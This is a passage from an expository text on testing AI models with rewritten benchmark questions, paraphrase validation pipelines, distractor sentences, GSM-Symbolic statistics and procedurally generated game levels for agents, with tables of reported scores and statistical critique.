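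### Synonyms and sentence structure

The next step is to change the words or the grammar while keeping the meaning. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, made each kind of change separately and tested 23 models, from one with 0.3 billion parameters to GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B. For the synonym version, they had the language model Llama-3.3-70B replace words while preserving technical terms. For the syntactic version, a program first parsed each sentence and identified the possible changes. For instance, it proposed switching from active to passive only if the sentence had a direct object and its main verb wasn't "have". The language model then made the change.

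They applied both methods to three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), SQuAD (questions whose answer is a phrase in a given passage) and AMEGA (open questions about clinical cases). The table shows the average drops in score, in percentage points for MMLU and SQuAD and in points out of 50 for AMEGA. Kendall's τ measures how closely the models' new ranking matches the original, and a value of 1 means the order is unchanged.

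| Benchmark | Questions | Drop, synonyms | Drop, syntax | τ, synonyms | τ, syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15,858 | 7.72 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD | 1,000 | 3.38 | 2.72 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA | 135 | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Kostić and colleagues tested each model for significance with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose result changed. If 120 answers go from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right, the test calculates how often chance would produce such a lopsided split among 160 changes. On MMLU, synonyms had a significant effect at the 0.001 level for 22 of the 23 models.

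An example from Kostić and colleagues gives reason to doubt their conclusion that models rely more on surface wording than on abstract linguistic competence. The original question asks which approach expresses the psychologist Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The synonym version changed the right option, "Hierarchy of needs", to "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong option, "Expectancy-value", to "Anticipation-benefit". The original options are names of theories, and a student who knew the theories could also be confused by the new wording. The study reports no human check of the rewrites, so an unknown part of the 7.72-point drop comes from questions that the rewriting spoiled. The much smaller drop on SQuAD fits this explanation, since there the rewriting model had to leave the answer phrase intact.

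Damaged terms might also help to explain why larger models' scores fell more on MMLU (the correlation between the drop and the logarithm of model size was 0.84), since damaging a term would not lower the score of a model that had not learned it. The smallest model scored 13.3% on the original questions, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so its score could hardly fall further. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models' scores tended to fall less.

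Changes in ranking also need careful interpretation. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. With 23 models, and so 253 pairs, a τ of 0.87 means that about 16 pairs swapped. On SQuAD, GPT-4.1-nano fell from 8th to 12th place with synonyms, and GPT-OSS-120b rose from 14th to 9th with new syntax. Kostić and colleagues attribute such shifts to the complexity of the tasks, but rankings also changed most on the two benchmarks with the fewest questions. Five models had original SQuAD scores between 75.4% and 77.2%, close enough for a handful of questions to reorder them. A second, independent synonym version would help to show whether the swaps were due to chance. If the rankings from the two versions differed from each other as much as from the original, the swaps would be little evidence about the models.

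### Paraphrases and how to check them

A full paraphrase, which can change both vocabulary and sentence structure, is the usual test for memorized wording. However, Singh and colleagues found that recent models' scores tend to drop very little on paraphrased questions. When the drop is this small, a few faulty items can account for all of it. Language models now write most paraphrases, so checking their output is very important.

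Golsefid's August 2026 study shows how an automatic check can work. It uses the 100 GSM8K problems that *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) had turned into templates. A language model rewrote each problem in seven ways, called families, at five levels of severity. Six families preserve the answer: paraphrase, typing noise, formatting, irrelevant sentences, padding, and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable.

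Every candidate then went through a series of gates:

1. A structural check confirms that the quantities needed for the answer are still there.
2. For paraphrases, noise and both kinds of added text, a language model judges whether the new text entails the original, meaning that the original must be true if the new text is.
3. A language model acting as judge checks the requirement particular to the family, such as whether an added sentence really is irrelevant.

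The third gate is necessary because a rewrite can pass the first two and still change the answer. If a rewrite of the duck problem adds that Janet puts 2 eggs in a hair mask, it keeps all the original numbers and statements, but she now earns 14 dollars instead of 18. Reformatted problems skip the second gate because their words don't change. For conflicting instructions, the judge is the only check on meaning.

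Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 (78.9%) passed. We can't tell from this pass rate how many faulty items got through, and Golsefid acknowledges that nobody has compared the judges with human annotators. The comparison could use a small sample. If someone checks 300 randomly chosen items that passed and finds no faults, the true fault rate among passing items is probably below 1%.

Severity, too, was measured after the rewriting. A language model asked for a heavy paraphrase may deliver a light one, so a candidate requested at level 3 but measured at level 2 counts as level 2. For five families, the measure is the share of text that changed,

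$$\text{score}=1-\frac{2M}{T},$$

where $M$ is the number of matching characters and $T$ is the combined length of the two texts. Adding 100 characters to a 100-character problem gives 1 − 200/300 = 0.33. The measure is reproducible, but it describes the amount of editing and not the difficulty. A hundred characters about the weather and a hundred about a neighbour's eggs get the same score. For conflicting instructions, severity is instead how explicit the conflict is, and the unanswerable problems have five types with no order of strength.

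Selection can also distort the comparison between severity levels. If variants of hard problems fail the gates more often at high severity, the remaining high-severity variants will come from easier source problems. Comparing only source problems that have variants at both levels avoids this.

The next table shows how four models scored on the original problems and on five of the families. Every row after the first gives stability, Golsefid's term for accuracy that gives more weight to heavily changed items.

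| Items | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.723 |
| Paraphrase | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.867 | 0.685 |
| Formatting | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.812 | 0.732 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.966 | 0.947 | 0.683 | 0.729 |
| Padding | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.648 | 0.776 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.692 | 0.561 |

Paraphrasing lowered every model's score, but by no more than four points. The 573 paraphrases came from only 100 source problems, so differences this small are close to what chance can produce.

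### Irrelevant and misleading additions

Adding a distracting sentence to the passage tests whether a model can ignore it, while the question stays the same. Jia and Liang made this a standard test in 2017 with SQuAD. Suppose a passage says that the Aare flows through Bern and the question is which river flows through Bern. Their method changes the names in the question, makes up an answer to the new question and combines the two into a statement, such as "The Lorne flows through Kern." Crowd workers correct the grammar, and the sentence goes at the end of the passage. Across sixteen models, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, fell from 75% to 36%. The 36% is a worst-case figure because the method tried several sentences on each model and kept the one that lowered its score most. Randomly chosen sentences did less harm. The models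 had apparently been matching words in the question with nearby words in the passage.

Mirzadeh and colleagues similarly created GSM-NoOp by adding clauses to word problems, with numbers that don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Adding such clauses reduced Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80.7% to 18.0%, GPT-4o's from 94.9% to 63.1%, and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%. Putting eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt helped some models considerably but made little difference for others.

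The kiwi problem is a fair test, but some of the other problems are less clear. One asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins if the buyers intend to give away 3 of the loaves and 2 of the muffins. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably take the "if" as an instruction to include it. Testing people on the same problems would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from ambiguous wording.

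Golsefid's table shows much smaller drops, although the results come from the same 100 source problems. Irrelevant sentences lowered o4-mini's score by about one point and GPT-4o-mini's by 21. The models, prompts and added text all differ from those in GSM-NoOp. Golsefid's pipeline accepted a sentence only if a judge found it irrelevant, whereas Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote clauses that looked relevant. Interpreting a drop in scores after text is added therefore requires reading that text.

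Adding a false statement to a question tests something different from adding an irrelevant one. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) rewrote questions about lung cancer in both ways. On questions that required a treatment decision, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.62 originally, 0.60 with redundant details and 0.33 with a false premise. There were only 17 source questions of this type, but the drop with a false premise is large and suggests that the model accepted what the user told it. That matters in medicine even if the model is good at ignoring redundant details.

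When a variant adds conflicting instructions to a question, the original gold label may no longer be right. Golsefid appended directives that ranged from a mild suggestion to a supposed command from an administrator, and still counted the original answer as correct. All four models fell below 80% of their baseline accuracy at some level of directive, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash only at the most explicit one. But if the user's message says to disregard part of the problem, a model that complies isn't obviously making a mistake. The drop measures which instruction the model follows, so the evaluator needs to state which one it should follow.

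### New names and numbers: GSM-Symbolic

GSM-Symbolic is the best-known attempt to test whether models have memorized particular problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues randomly chose 100 problems from the GSM8K test set and turned each into a template. They marked the names and numbers as variables, gave each variable a range, and wrote conditions that keep the problem sensible. For the duck problem, with *n* eggs laid, *a* eaten and *b* used for baking, the conditions would include *n* > *a* + *b*, so that some eggs are left to sell. If baking took a quarter of the eggs, *n* would also have to be divisible by four. The answer becomes a formula that a program evaluates for each new set of values.

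A program then checked that the template contained none of the original values, that the original values met the conditions, and that they produced the original answer. People reviewed ten random instances per template. Any question that fewer than two of the models answered correctly was reviewed again.

Each template produced 50 instances, giving 5,000 questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues arranged these as 50 test sets, each with one version of all 100 problems, and ran 25 models on them. On the original 100 problems, 21 of the models scored well above the centre of their 50 new scores, often by more than a standard deviation. Changing only the names had little effect on the average, while changing the numbers lowered it. Scores also varied from set to set. Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores were about 15 points apart.

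They then made the problems longer. One template gives the price of a phone call as 0.60 dollars a minute for the first 10 minutes and 0.50 after that, so 60 minutes cost 31 dollars. The first extension lowers the price to 0.30 after 25 minutes, which makes the call cost 24 dollars. The second adds a 25% discount on bills above 10 dollars and brings it to 18. The results for four of the models, in percent, were:

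| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results as a sign that language models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally. The extended problems are weak evidence for that, because they are harder for anyone and o1-preview handled them about as well as the short ones. The claim about memorization depends mainly on the first two columns of figures, where the differences are small.

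Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argued in 2025 that these differences had been over-read. The original analysis asked whether the 50 new scores differed on average from the score on the original problems, and treated the latter as an exact number. For Phi-3-mini, the 50 scores have a mean of 80.7 and a standard deviation of 2.94, which gives a standard error of 2.94/√50 = 0.42. The original 85.0 is then about ten standard errors away. But the 85.0 comes from just 100 questions and has a standard error of its own,

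$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times 0.15}{100}}=0.036,$$

or 3.6 points. When the comparison includes it, the gap of 4.3 points is only 1.2 standard errors, and chance would produce one at least that large almost a quarter of the time. Mirzadeh and colleagues discuss the criticism in a revised version of their paper. They defend their own assumptions but concede that under those of Ivanova and colleagues, the results would not be significant.

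The variation between sets is also no larger than chance could produce. Phi-3.5-mini solved 82.1% of questions on average. If a model has that chance of solving each question, its scores on sets of 100 will have a standard deviation of 3.8 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically be about 17 points apart, slightly more than the 15 observed. Still, someone who had mastered a procedure would solve nearly every version of a problem, so the variation does show that many models were unreliable on some templates.

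Treating every question as independent isn't quite right either, since 50 versions of one problem share its difficulty (clustered standard errors are one remedy). Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran 20 of the open models and used a method that takes the templates into account. With $p_{ij}$ for the chance of a correct answer to version $j$ of problem $i$, their model is

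$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\beta_0+\beta_1 v_{ij}+u_i,$$

where $v_{ij}$ is 1 for a variant and 0 for the original, and $u_i$ captures how easy the problem is. If $\beta_1$ is reliably different from zero, being a variant matters. It was for 8 of the 20 models, before any correction for running 20 tests. Chance alone would be expected to produce about one, so some of the effects are probably real. For the other 12, the data can't establish that there was no drop, because 100 source problems are too few to detect a loss of three or four points reliably.

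Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close. They measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in a question. For the duck problem, the sum is 2.58 with the numbers 16, 3, 4 and 2, and 3.26 with 20, 5, 6 and 3. When they added this measure to their statistical model, the effect of being a variant was no longer significant for 4 of the 8 AI models. Larger numbers are therefore a plausible alternative to memorization as an explanation for those drops, but the result doesn't prove this, because adding a related variable also makes each estimate less certain.

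They tried to separate the causes by changing the prompt. When a model wrote a short Python program and left the calculation to the computer, number size stopped mattering. Phi-2's drop disappeared under this prompt but not under two reworded prompts, which points to weak arithmetic. Scores for Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral dropped only with the standard prompt, and number size didn't explain the drop, so learned patterns are the most likely cause for those two models. All of these models are small and now old, and the newer ones that Singh and colleagues tested lost little on GSM-Symbolic.

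Anyone making a new set of this kind can avoid most of the dispute by drawing numbers of the same size as the originals and starting from several hundred source problems, since more versions of the same 100 problems add little precision.

### Small edits that change the answer

Changing the numbers in a question changes the answer but normally not the method, while other equally small edits require a different judgment or method. Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets, which use such edits, in 2020. Experts, often the people who built the dataset, take a test item and make a few minimal changes that typically alter the gold label. For example, changing "I expected to be bored, and I was not" to "I expected to be bored, and I was" turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one. A model that relies on an annotation artifact, such as the word "bored", will give both reviews the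 same label.

Gardner and colleagues did this for ten datasets and found drops of up to 25 points. They also reported consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every item right. This measure is strict, since a model with an independent 90% chance of getting each item right would get all the items in a set of four right only 66% of the time. The experts didn't select items to defeat a particular model, so a drop on a contrast set is better evidence about the model than a drop on adversarially chosen items.

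MATH-Perturb, which Huang and colleagues published in 2025, applies the idea to competition mathematics and distinguishes simple edits from hard ones. For example, a problem might be to find the smallest value of *x*² − 6*x* + 11. Rewriting the expression as (*x* − 3)² + 2 shows that the answer is 2. A simple edit changes the coefficients, and the same method still works. A hard edit might add the condition that *x* must be at least 5. The old method still gives 2, but the right answer is now 6.

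The benchmark has 279 problems with edits of each kind. On the hard edits, o1-mini lost about 16 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13. Both models date from 2024, so the figures don't describe current systems. Huang and colleagues also noticed models applying the familiar method without checking whether it still worked. Scores may also have dropped because the hard versions are more difficult, but the wrong answers help to distinguish the two explanations. In the example, a model that answers 2 has probably used the old method, while a different wrong answer suggests that it couldn't solve the new problem.

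Another edit reverses the question. *GSM-Plus-BN* (Paul, Karim and colleagues, 2026), which translates GSM-Plus into Bengali, lists reversal among the eight changes in GSM-Plus. The reversed duck problem would give Janet's earnings of 18 dollars and ask how many eggs the ducks lay. The facts and numbers are familiar, but the model has to work back from the result. A drop in score may therefore reflect either memorized steps or the extra difficulty of working backwards. In the Bengali version, the score may also drop because the model is worse at Bengali.

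The most drastic small edit leaves a question with no answer. Golsefid's seventh family contains five versions of this. When a necessary fact was missing, the four models recognized the problem 92% to 95% of the time. When the question rested on an impossible premise, the three models from OpenAI and Google did so only 7% to 8% of the time, while the much smaller Phi4-mini did so 47% of the time. Otherwise, they mostly did the arithmetic and gave a number. The instruction to give a final numerical answer in a fixed format may have discouraged objections, though the models still objected to missing facts. An evaluator could test this by running the same items with a prompt that explicitly allows "This can't be answered" as a reply.

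## Generating game levels and environments

Procedural generation uses a program to create test items, so it doesn't need a source item as rewriting does. The technique comes from games, where programs build levels for people to play. Researchers now use it to test agents, which are AI systems that act step by step in an environment. For example, testing an agent on new mazes can show whether it has learned to solve mazes or has only memorized one route.

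### From dice to level generators

Risi and Togelius (2019), in *Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation*, trace the method to a 1976 dungeon generator that people ran by hand, with dice, for the role-playing game Dungeons and Dragons. The video game Rogue (1980) built a new dungeon each time someone played, partly because its creators wanted to be surprised by their own game. Elite (1984) offered thousands of planets on a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory by rebuilding each star system from a random seed whenever the player visited it, and benchmarks use seeds in the same way.

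AI researchers turned to level generators because their agents were overfitting. The standard test for game-playing agents was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games with fixed levels and very little randomness, so an agent could do well by learning those particular levels rather than how to play the game in general.

Risi and Togelius classify generators by their representation and their generation method. The representation is the form in which the program describes a level, and it is either designed by hand or learned from existing levels. The generation method is how the program produces a particular level.

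| Generation method | How it works | Example | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive | Follows fixed rules once, with no retries | Dungeons in Rogue | Hand-designed |
| Generate-and-test | Makes a world and starts again if it fails a check | Worlds in Dwarf Fortress | Hand-designed |
| Search-based | Varies candidates repeatedly and keeps those with the best scores | The board game Yavalath | Hand-designed |
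| Search in a learned model | A neural network learns what levels look like, and a search picks from its output | Super Mario Bros. segments with many jumps | Learned |
| Learned generation | A program learns by trial and error to edit a level step by step | Two-dimensional levels made by PCGRL | Hand-designed |

The search that produced Yavalath began with a few dozen known games, including Checkers and Hex. Software played each candidate, and the score depended partly on how often the game ended in a draw and how often the lead changed. Yavalath was good enough to sell in shops.

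Levels generated by learned models need more checking, because small errors do more harm in a level than in an image. An impossibly long jump, for example, makes a Mario level unplayable. Neural networks mostly pick up local patterns, but whether a level works can depend on features that are far apart, such as a key and the door it opens. Most test generators therefore use constructive methods, whose rules can guarantee a playable level and are easy to debug.

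### Setting up the test

The evaluator first decides what varies between levels. In *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) define a task as a distribution of levels that require a common skill. Each level is generated from a seed or a set of parameters, and levels may differ in layout, starting position, or the colour and location of objects. The agent aims for a high average return (total reward) over the distribution.

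Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, describe such a generator for a simplified version of The Legend of Zelda. The player has to take a key and leave through a door without being killed. The program builds a level in five steps:

1. It draws a maze with Prim's algorithm.
2. It removes some of the walls at random.
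3. It puts the player on a random empty tile.
4. It puts the key and the door at random places far from the player.
5. It adds enemies, also far from the player.

These rules ensure that a route exists. Prim's algorithm connects every open tile of the maze, and removing walls can only add routes, so the player can always reach the key and the door. If the rules don't guarantee a route, the evaluator can run a path-finding program or a full solver on every level and discard the failures. A level also has to be solvable in the time allowed. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) requires this of its 474 generated games, in which a model has a limited budget for asking questions to work out hidden information.

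Next, the evaluator assigns some seeds to training and others to testing. In *Leveraging weights signals* (2025), agents trained on 20 levels of the platform game CoinRun and then played 500 levels with new seeds. Different seeds can produce the same level. Justesen and colleagues estimate that their generators can make about 10⁸ levels at low difficulty and 10²⁴ at high difficulty, so repeats are rare. But a generator with few possible layouts will repeat itself, as the duck program does. The evaluator can catch these duplicates by comparing the levels themselves.

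Difficulty needs the same control as in rewritten questions. The Zelda generator has a difficulty setting from 0 to 1 that adds enemies and makes the maze more complex. The evaluator can test whether such a setting works by having people or reference agents play levels at each value. In *On the Evaluation of Procedural Level Generation Systems*, Withington, Cook and Tokarchuk (2024) surveyed 86 level generators and found that researchers most often judged them by a numerical score for each level's quality. They argue that no single number can capture a level's quality and that such scores can mislead. More informative checks in their survey include whether people or programs can finish the levels, whether the generator produces the characteristics its user asks for, and how much the levels in a sample differ.

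*AutoEnv* (2025) shows how uncontrolled differences in difficulty can distort a comparison. A language model wrote its environments, and some had misleading descriptions that reversed the usual meanings of things. Models scored slightly higher on these (40.69% on average) than on the ordinary ones. But when the researchers reversed only the descriptions of ordinary environments, the tasks became harder. The environments originally written with misleading descriptions were probably simpler in other ways.

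The last step is to measure the generalization gap, which is the average return on the training levels minus the average return on the test levels:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{|S_{\text{train}}|}\sum_{l\in S_{\text{train}}}R(l)-\frac{1}{|S_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{l\in S_{\text{test}}}R(l).$$

Here $R(l)$ is the agent's return on level $l$. Games award points on different scales, so evaluators usually normalize first. Berseth (2026), in *Agentick*, a benchmark of 37 generated grid-world tasks, uses

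$$\text{normalized score}=\frac{R_{\text{agent}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{reference}}-R_{\text{random}}},$$

where $R_{\text{random}}$ is the return from random actions and $R_{\text{reference}}$ comes from a hand-written program that solves the task. An agent that does no better than random gets 0, and one that matches the reference gets 1.

Justesen and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and their results illustrate the calculation. The table gives the agents' average points in Zelda after 60 million training steps. Levels 0 and 4 are two of the game's five human-designed levels, and the last column covers generated levels at the highest difficulty.

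| Training levels | Level 0 | Level 4 | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 only | 6.97 | −0.58 | 0.51 |
| Levels 0 to 3 | 6.95 | 1.91 | 2.37 |
| Generated, highest difficulty | 2.40 | −0.62 | 3.56 |
| Generated, harder as the agent improves | 2.67 | 0.96 | 4.28 |
| *Random actions* | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| *Maximum possible* | 8.00 | 8.00 | 6.87 |

With the maximum score as the reference, the agent trained only on level 0 has a normalized score of (6.97 − 0.26)/(8.00 − 0.26) = 0.87 on that level. On level 4, its score is (−0.58 − 0.18)/(8.00 − 0.18) = −0.10, which is worse than random play. Someone who saw only the level 0 score would probably have concluded that the agent could play Zelda.

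### Procgen and the number of training levels

Justesen and colleagues compared a few training conditions in four games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) measured how the gap between training and test performance depends on the number of training levels. Its benchmark, Procgen, has 16 games in the style of Atari, each with its own level generator. An earlier benchmark based on Sonic the Hedgehog split the original game's levels into training and test sets, but there were so few levels that agents struggled to generalize and progress was hard to measure. CoinRun, the first Procgen game, addressed this problem with a generator that can make both sets as large as necessary.

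The generators vary the layout, the images, and where and when objects appear. Cobbe and colleagues believe, but don't guarantee, that more than 99% of the levels in each game are solvable. If 1% of levels are impossible, even a perfect agent can finish only 99%, which matters little until agents get close to that limit. Each game has an easy and a hard setting, which shift the whole distribution of difficulty. Levels still vary widely within each setting, so a comparison needs averages over many levels.

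For each game, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, for 200 million steps per set, and tested them on held-out levels. Agents overfitted strongly to the small sets in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In many games, performance on the training levels also improved as the set grew beyond a certain size. Image classifiers normally do worse on their training data as the set grows, because a larger set is harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a varied set of levels works as a curriculum, in which learning some levels helps the agent with others.

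The size of the gap therefore depends on the number of training levels as well as on the agent, so a reported gap means little without that number. Repeating the full experiment for every new method would take too much computing time, since a single training run on one game takes about 24 hours on a graphics processor. Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels and testing on unseen ones. They chose 500 because agents begin to generalize near that point, which leaves room for better methods to improve on the results. On the easy setting, which needs about an eighth of the computing power, they recommend 200 levels.

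A small gap between training and test scores can still be a bad result. In some Procgen games, the gap was small only because agents also did poorly on the training levels, so evaluators should report both scores along with the gap.

Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on levels that always came in the same order, as in many Atari games. The agent starts on level one, moves to the next level when it succeeds and goes back to the beginning when it fails. During training, agents became competent at the first several levels of most games, and their scores rose as they would in ordinary learning. When the researchers then put the levels in random order, performance collapsed. The agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general, which could not be seen from their training scores. They had rarely got past the twentieth level in training, so the cause may have been the small number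 of levels they saw more than the fixed order.

### What the generator leaves out

Generated levels test generalization only to other levels that the same program could make. Justesen and colleagues trained an agent to play Frogs, a version of the road-crossing game Frogger, on generated levels that became harder as the agent improved. It won 57% of new generated levels at the highest difficulty but none of its games on the five human-designed levels.

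To find out why, they generated 1,000 levels for each game and plotted them with the human-designed levels, using principal component analysis (which finds the directions in which the data varies most) to reduce each level to two coordinates. One human-designed Frogs level was far from all the others because it had a river on the starting row, which the generator never produced. In Boulderdash, a game of digging for gems, all five human-designed levels were outliers. The generator made varied, cave-like spaces, while people had designed levels with a fixed amount of open space. In Solarfox, the human-designed levels fell inside the generator's clusters, and agents did about equally well on both kinds.

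A plot like this takes little effort and can reveal a missing type of level before anyone trains an agent. It doesn't explain every failure, though. Four of the five Frogs levels were close to a cluster of generated levels, but the agent lost on those too, and Justesen and colleagues couldn't say exactly why.

In the Zelda table, the agent trained on countless generated levels at the highest difficulty scored −0.62 on level 4, while the agent trained on just four human-designed levels scored 1.91. A few levels from the right distribution were more useful there than many varied levels from a narrow generator.

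More recent results with language models also suggest that the source of the levels matters, but they are harder to interpret. In *GVGAI-LLM*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) had language models play two sets of levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Gemini-3-flash won 68% of its games on one set and 4% on the other, and o3-mini won 52% and 0%. A planning program that had won an international competition also dropped from 24% to 0%, so the second set is probably harder in itself. The study describes the easier set as generated and the harder one as human-designed. But these labels may be unreliable, because it also describes the standard Zelda and Boulderdash levels as generated, while Justesen and colleagues, working with the same platform, call its levels human-designed. The results show that two sets of levels with identical rules can differ greatly in difficulty,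 but they are weak evidence that generation caused the difference.

Levels can also differ only on the surface. If a generator changes the colours of the doors and the background but always puts the key in the same corner, an agent can memorize the route and pass on every new seed. Testers can find out which kind of change the agent can handle by varying the appearance while the layout stays fixed, then varying the layout while the appearance stays fixed. Even new layouts may not require a new strategy. In Agentick, one hand-written program per task provides the reference score on all of that task's levels, so a new seed, like new numbers in the duck problem, mostly tests whether an agent can apply a method.

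The same issue arises for computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software by clicking and typing. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes varying the file names, screen layouts and data values in their tasks, and adding seeded disturbances such as network delays. An agent then could not pass by repeating memorized clicks. But if the task is always to rename a file and attach it to an email, new names and layouts reveal little about how the agent would handle a different task.

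### Environments for language-model agents

In Procgen, the evaluator chooses the training levels and so knows which ones the agent has seen. Language models have already been trained, usually on undisclosed data, so the evaluator can't directly calculate the gap between scores on seen and unseen levels. Newly generated levels are still useful because the model is unlikely to have seen them. To look for memorization, the evaluator can compare scores on new levels with scores on published levels of the same difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues did with their handwritten maths problems.

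Agentick can be used to compare language models with agents that learn from scratch. Each task has four difficulty levels, which vary the grid size, number of objects and length of play. Each level of a task has 25 fixed test seeds and a separate pool of 2,000 training seeds. Twenty-five episodes give only a rough estimate of an agent's success rate at one level. If the agent succeeds half the time, the standard error is 10 percentage points, compared with less than one point over all 3,700 test episodes.

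The highest normalized score among the 31 configurations was 0.447, from Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model that Berseth had trained on 250,000 example moves from the reference programs. GPT-5 mini scored 0.309 without any training on the tasks, and agents that learned from pixels by reinforcement learning scored 0.287. The trained model's lead over GPT-5 mini reflects practice on the same kinds of task. The comparison included only small versions of closed models, so the results don't show what the strongest systems could do.

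The format in which models received the level made a large difference. Maps drawn with text characters worked better than descriptions in sentences, and prompting models to reason before each move multiplied their scores by 3 to 10. Generated levels need the same care with format as exam questions. Berseth publishes the test seeds, which lets anyone reproduce a result but also lets a developer train on the test levels. A private set of seeds, run by someone else, would guard against such training.

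Agentick's tasks are designed by hand. Language models can also write whole environments, but many of these don't work. In *AutoEnv*, 60% of the environments generated from fully automatic descriptions passed all the checks, compared with 80% when people reviewed the descriptions first. The two groups used different themes, and the reviewed group had only 25, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Other projects generate environments mainly for training. *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents* (2025), for instance, builds simulated software tools to train language models.

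A generated game can run without crashing and still not match the request, so a benchmark built from generated games needs someone to play them. *GameCraft-Bench* (2026) asked coding agents to build 140 games and found that they often produced playable games that lacked requested mechanics or content. An agent based on Opus 4.7, one of the strongest in the test, scored 55% for core mechanics and 39% for depth of content.

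### AI GameStore

*AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used a four-stage process that combines a language model with human checks to build 100 test games. The process starts from popular games instead of invented rules, so that the environments reflect what people choose to play.

1. **Selection.** They collected about 7,500 games from Apple's App Store and Steam, a store for computer games, and kept those with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then judged which ones were suitable, for example because they have a score and take only a few minutes to play. This left 100.
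2. **Generation and repair.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each game from a description. A language model wrote test scripts that simulated play and fixed the bugs they found. A person then played the game and described what was wrong, and the model revised it, in 4.7 rounds on average. The whole process took about 30 minutes per game.
3. **Annotation.** Three people rated how much each game demands of seven abilities, including memory, planning and physical reasoning.
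4. **Play.** People and models played under the same limit of two minutes of game time.

To check that the new versions resembled the originals, 25 people each played a new version, then watched clips of its original and of an unrelated game. They rated how similar each game's mechanics were to the new version's on a scale of 0 to 100, giving the original 85.6 and the unrelated game 16.8. The original is easy to tell from an unrelated game, so the result confirms that the new versions are recognizable but not that they are as difficult as the originals.

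Ying and colleagues recruited 106 people, who played ten games each, and tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models are too slow for real-time play, so the games paused every second while the model chose its next actions. Each score was a percentage of the median human score, limited to between 1 and 10,000, and the overall result was the geometric mean over all the games. GPT-5.2 came first with about 8%, but the differences among the top six models were not statistically significant.

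The 8% is a geometric mean, which gives great weight to failures, so it isn't a typical score. Models made almost no progress on 30% to 40% of the games and reached roughly 10% to 30% of the human median on most of the others. If a model scores 25 on two thirds of the games and the minimum of 1 on the rest, its geometric mean is 25^(2/3) = 8.5, while its ordinary average is 17. Both figures show a large gap between models and people, but the 8% depends on the choice of 1 as the minimum score.

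Slow reactions don't seem to explain the gap, because models did about as badly on games that require little timing. The software connecting the models to the games may explain part of it. On the ten public games, Claude Code, an agent program running Opus 4.6, scored 12.46, compared with 5.91 for Opus 4.5 in the standard setup. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that the software matters, but the model changed as well. With only ten games, the 95% confidence interval for the 5.91 score is also wide, from 2 to 17. All seven models in the main test date from 2025, so their scores don't measure how well current systems play.

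Every game in the collection uses only the keyboard and lasts two minutes, which rules out long-term planning. None of them mainly tests memory. Ying and colleagues keep 90 of the 100 games private to limit contamination, but the games are based on famous originals, and a model that recognizes Angry Birds already knows roughly what to do. *OmniGameArena* (2026), another game benchmark, checks for such recognition by showing a model screenshots and asking it to name the game and describe its rules. It found that models could easily recognize the games in existing benchmarks.

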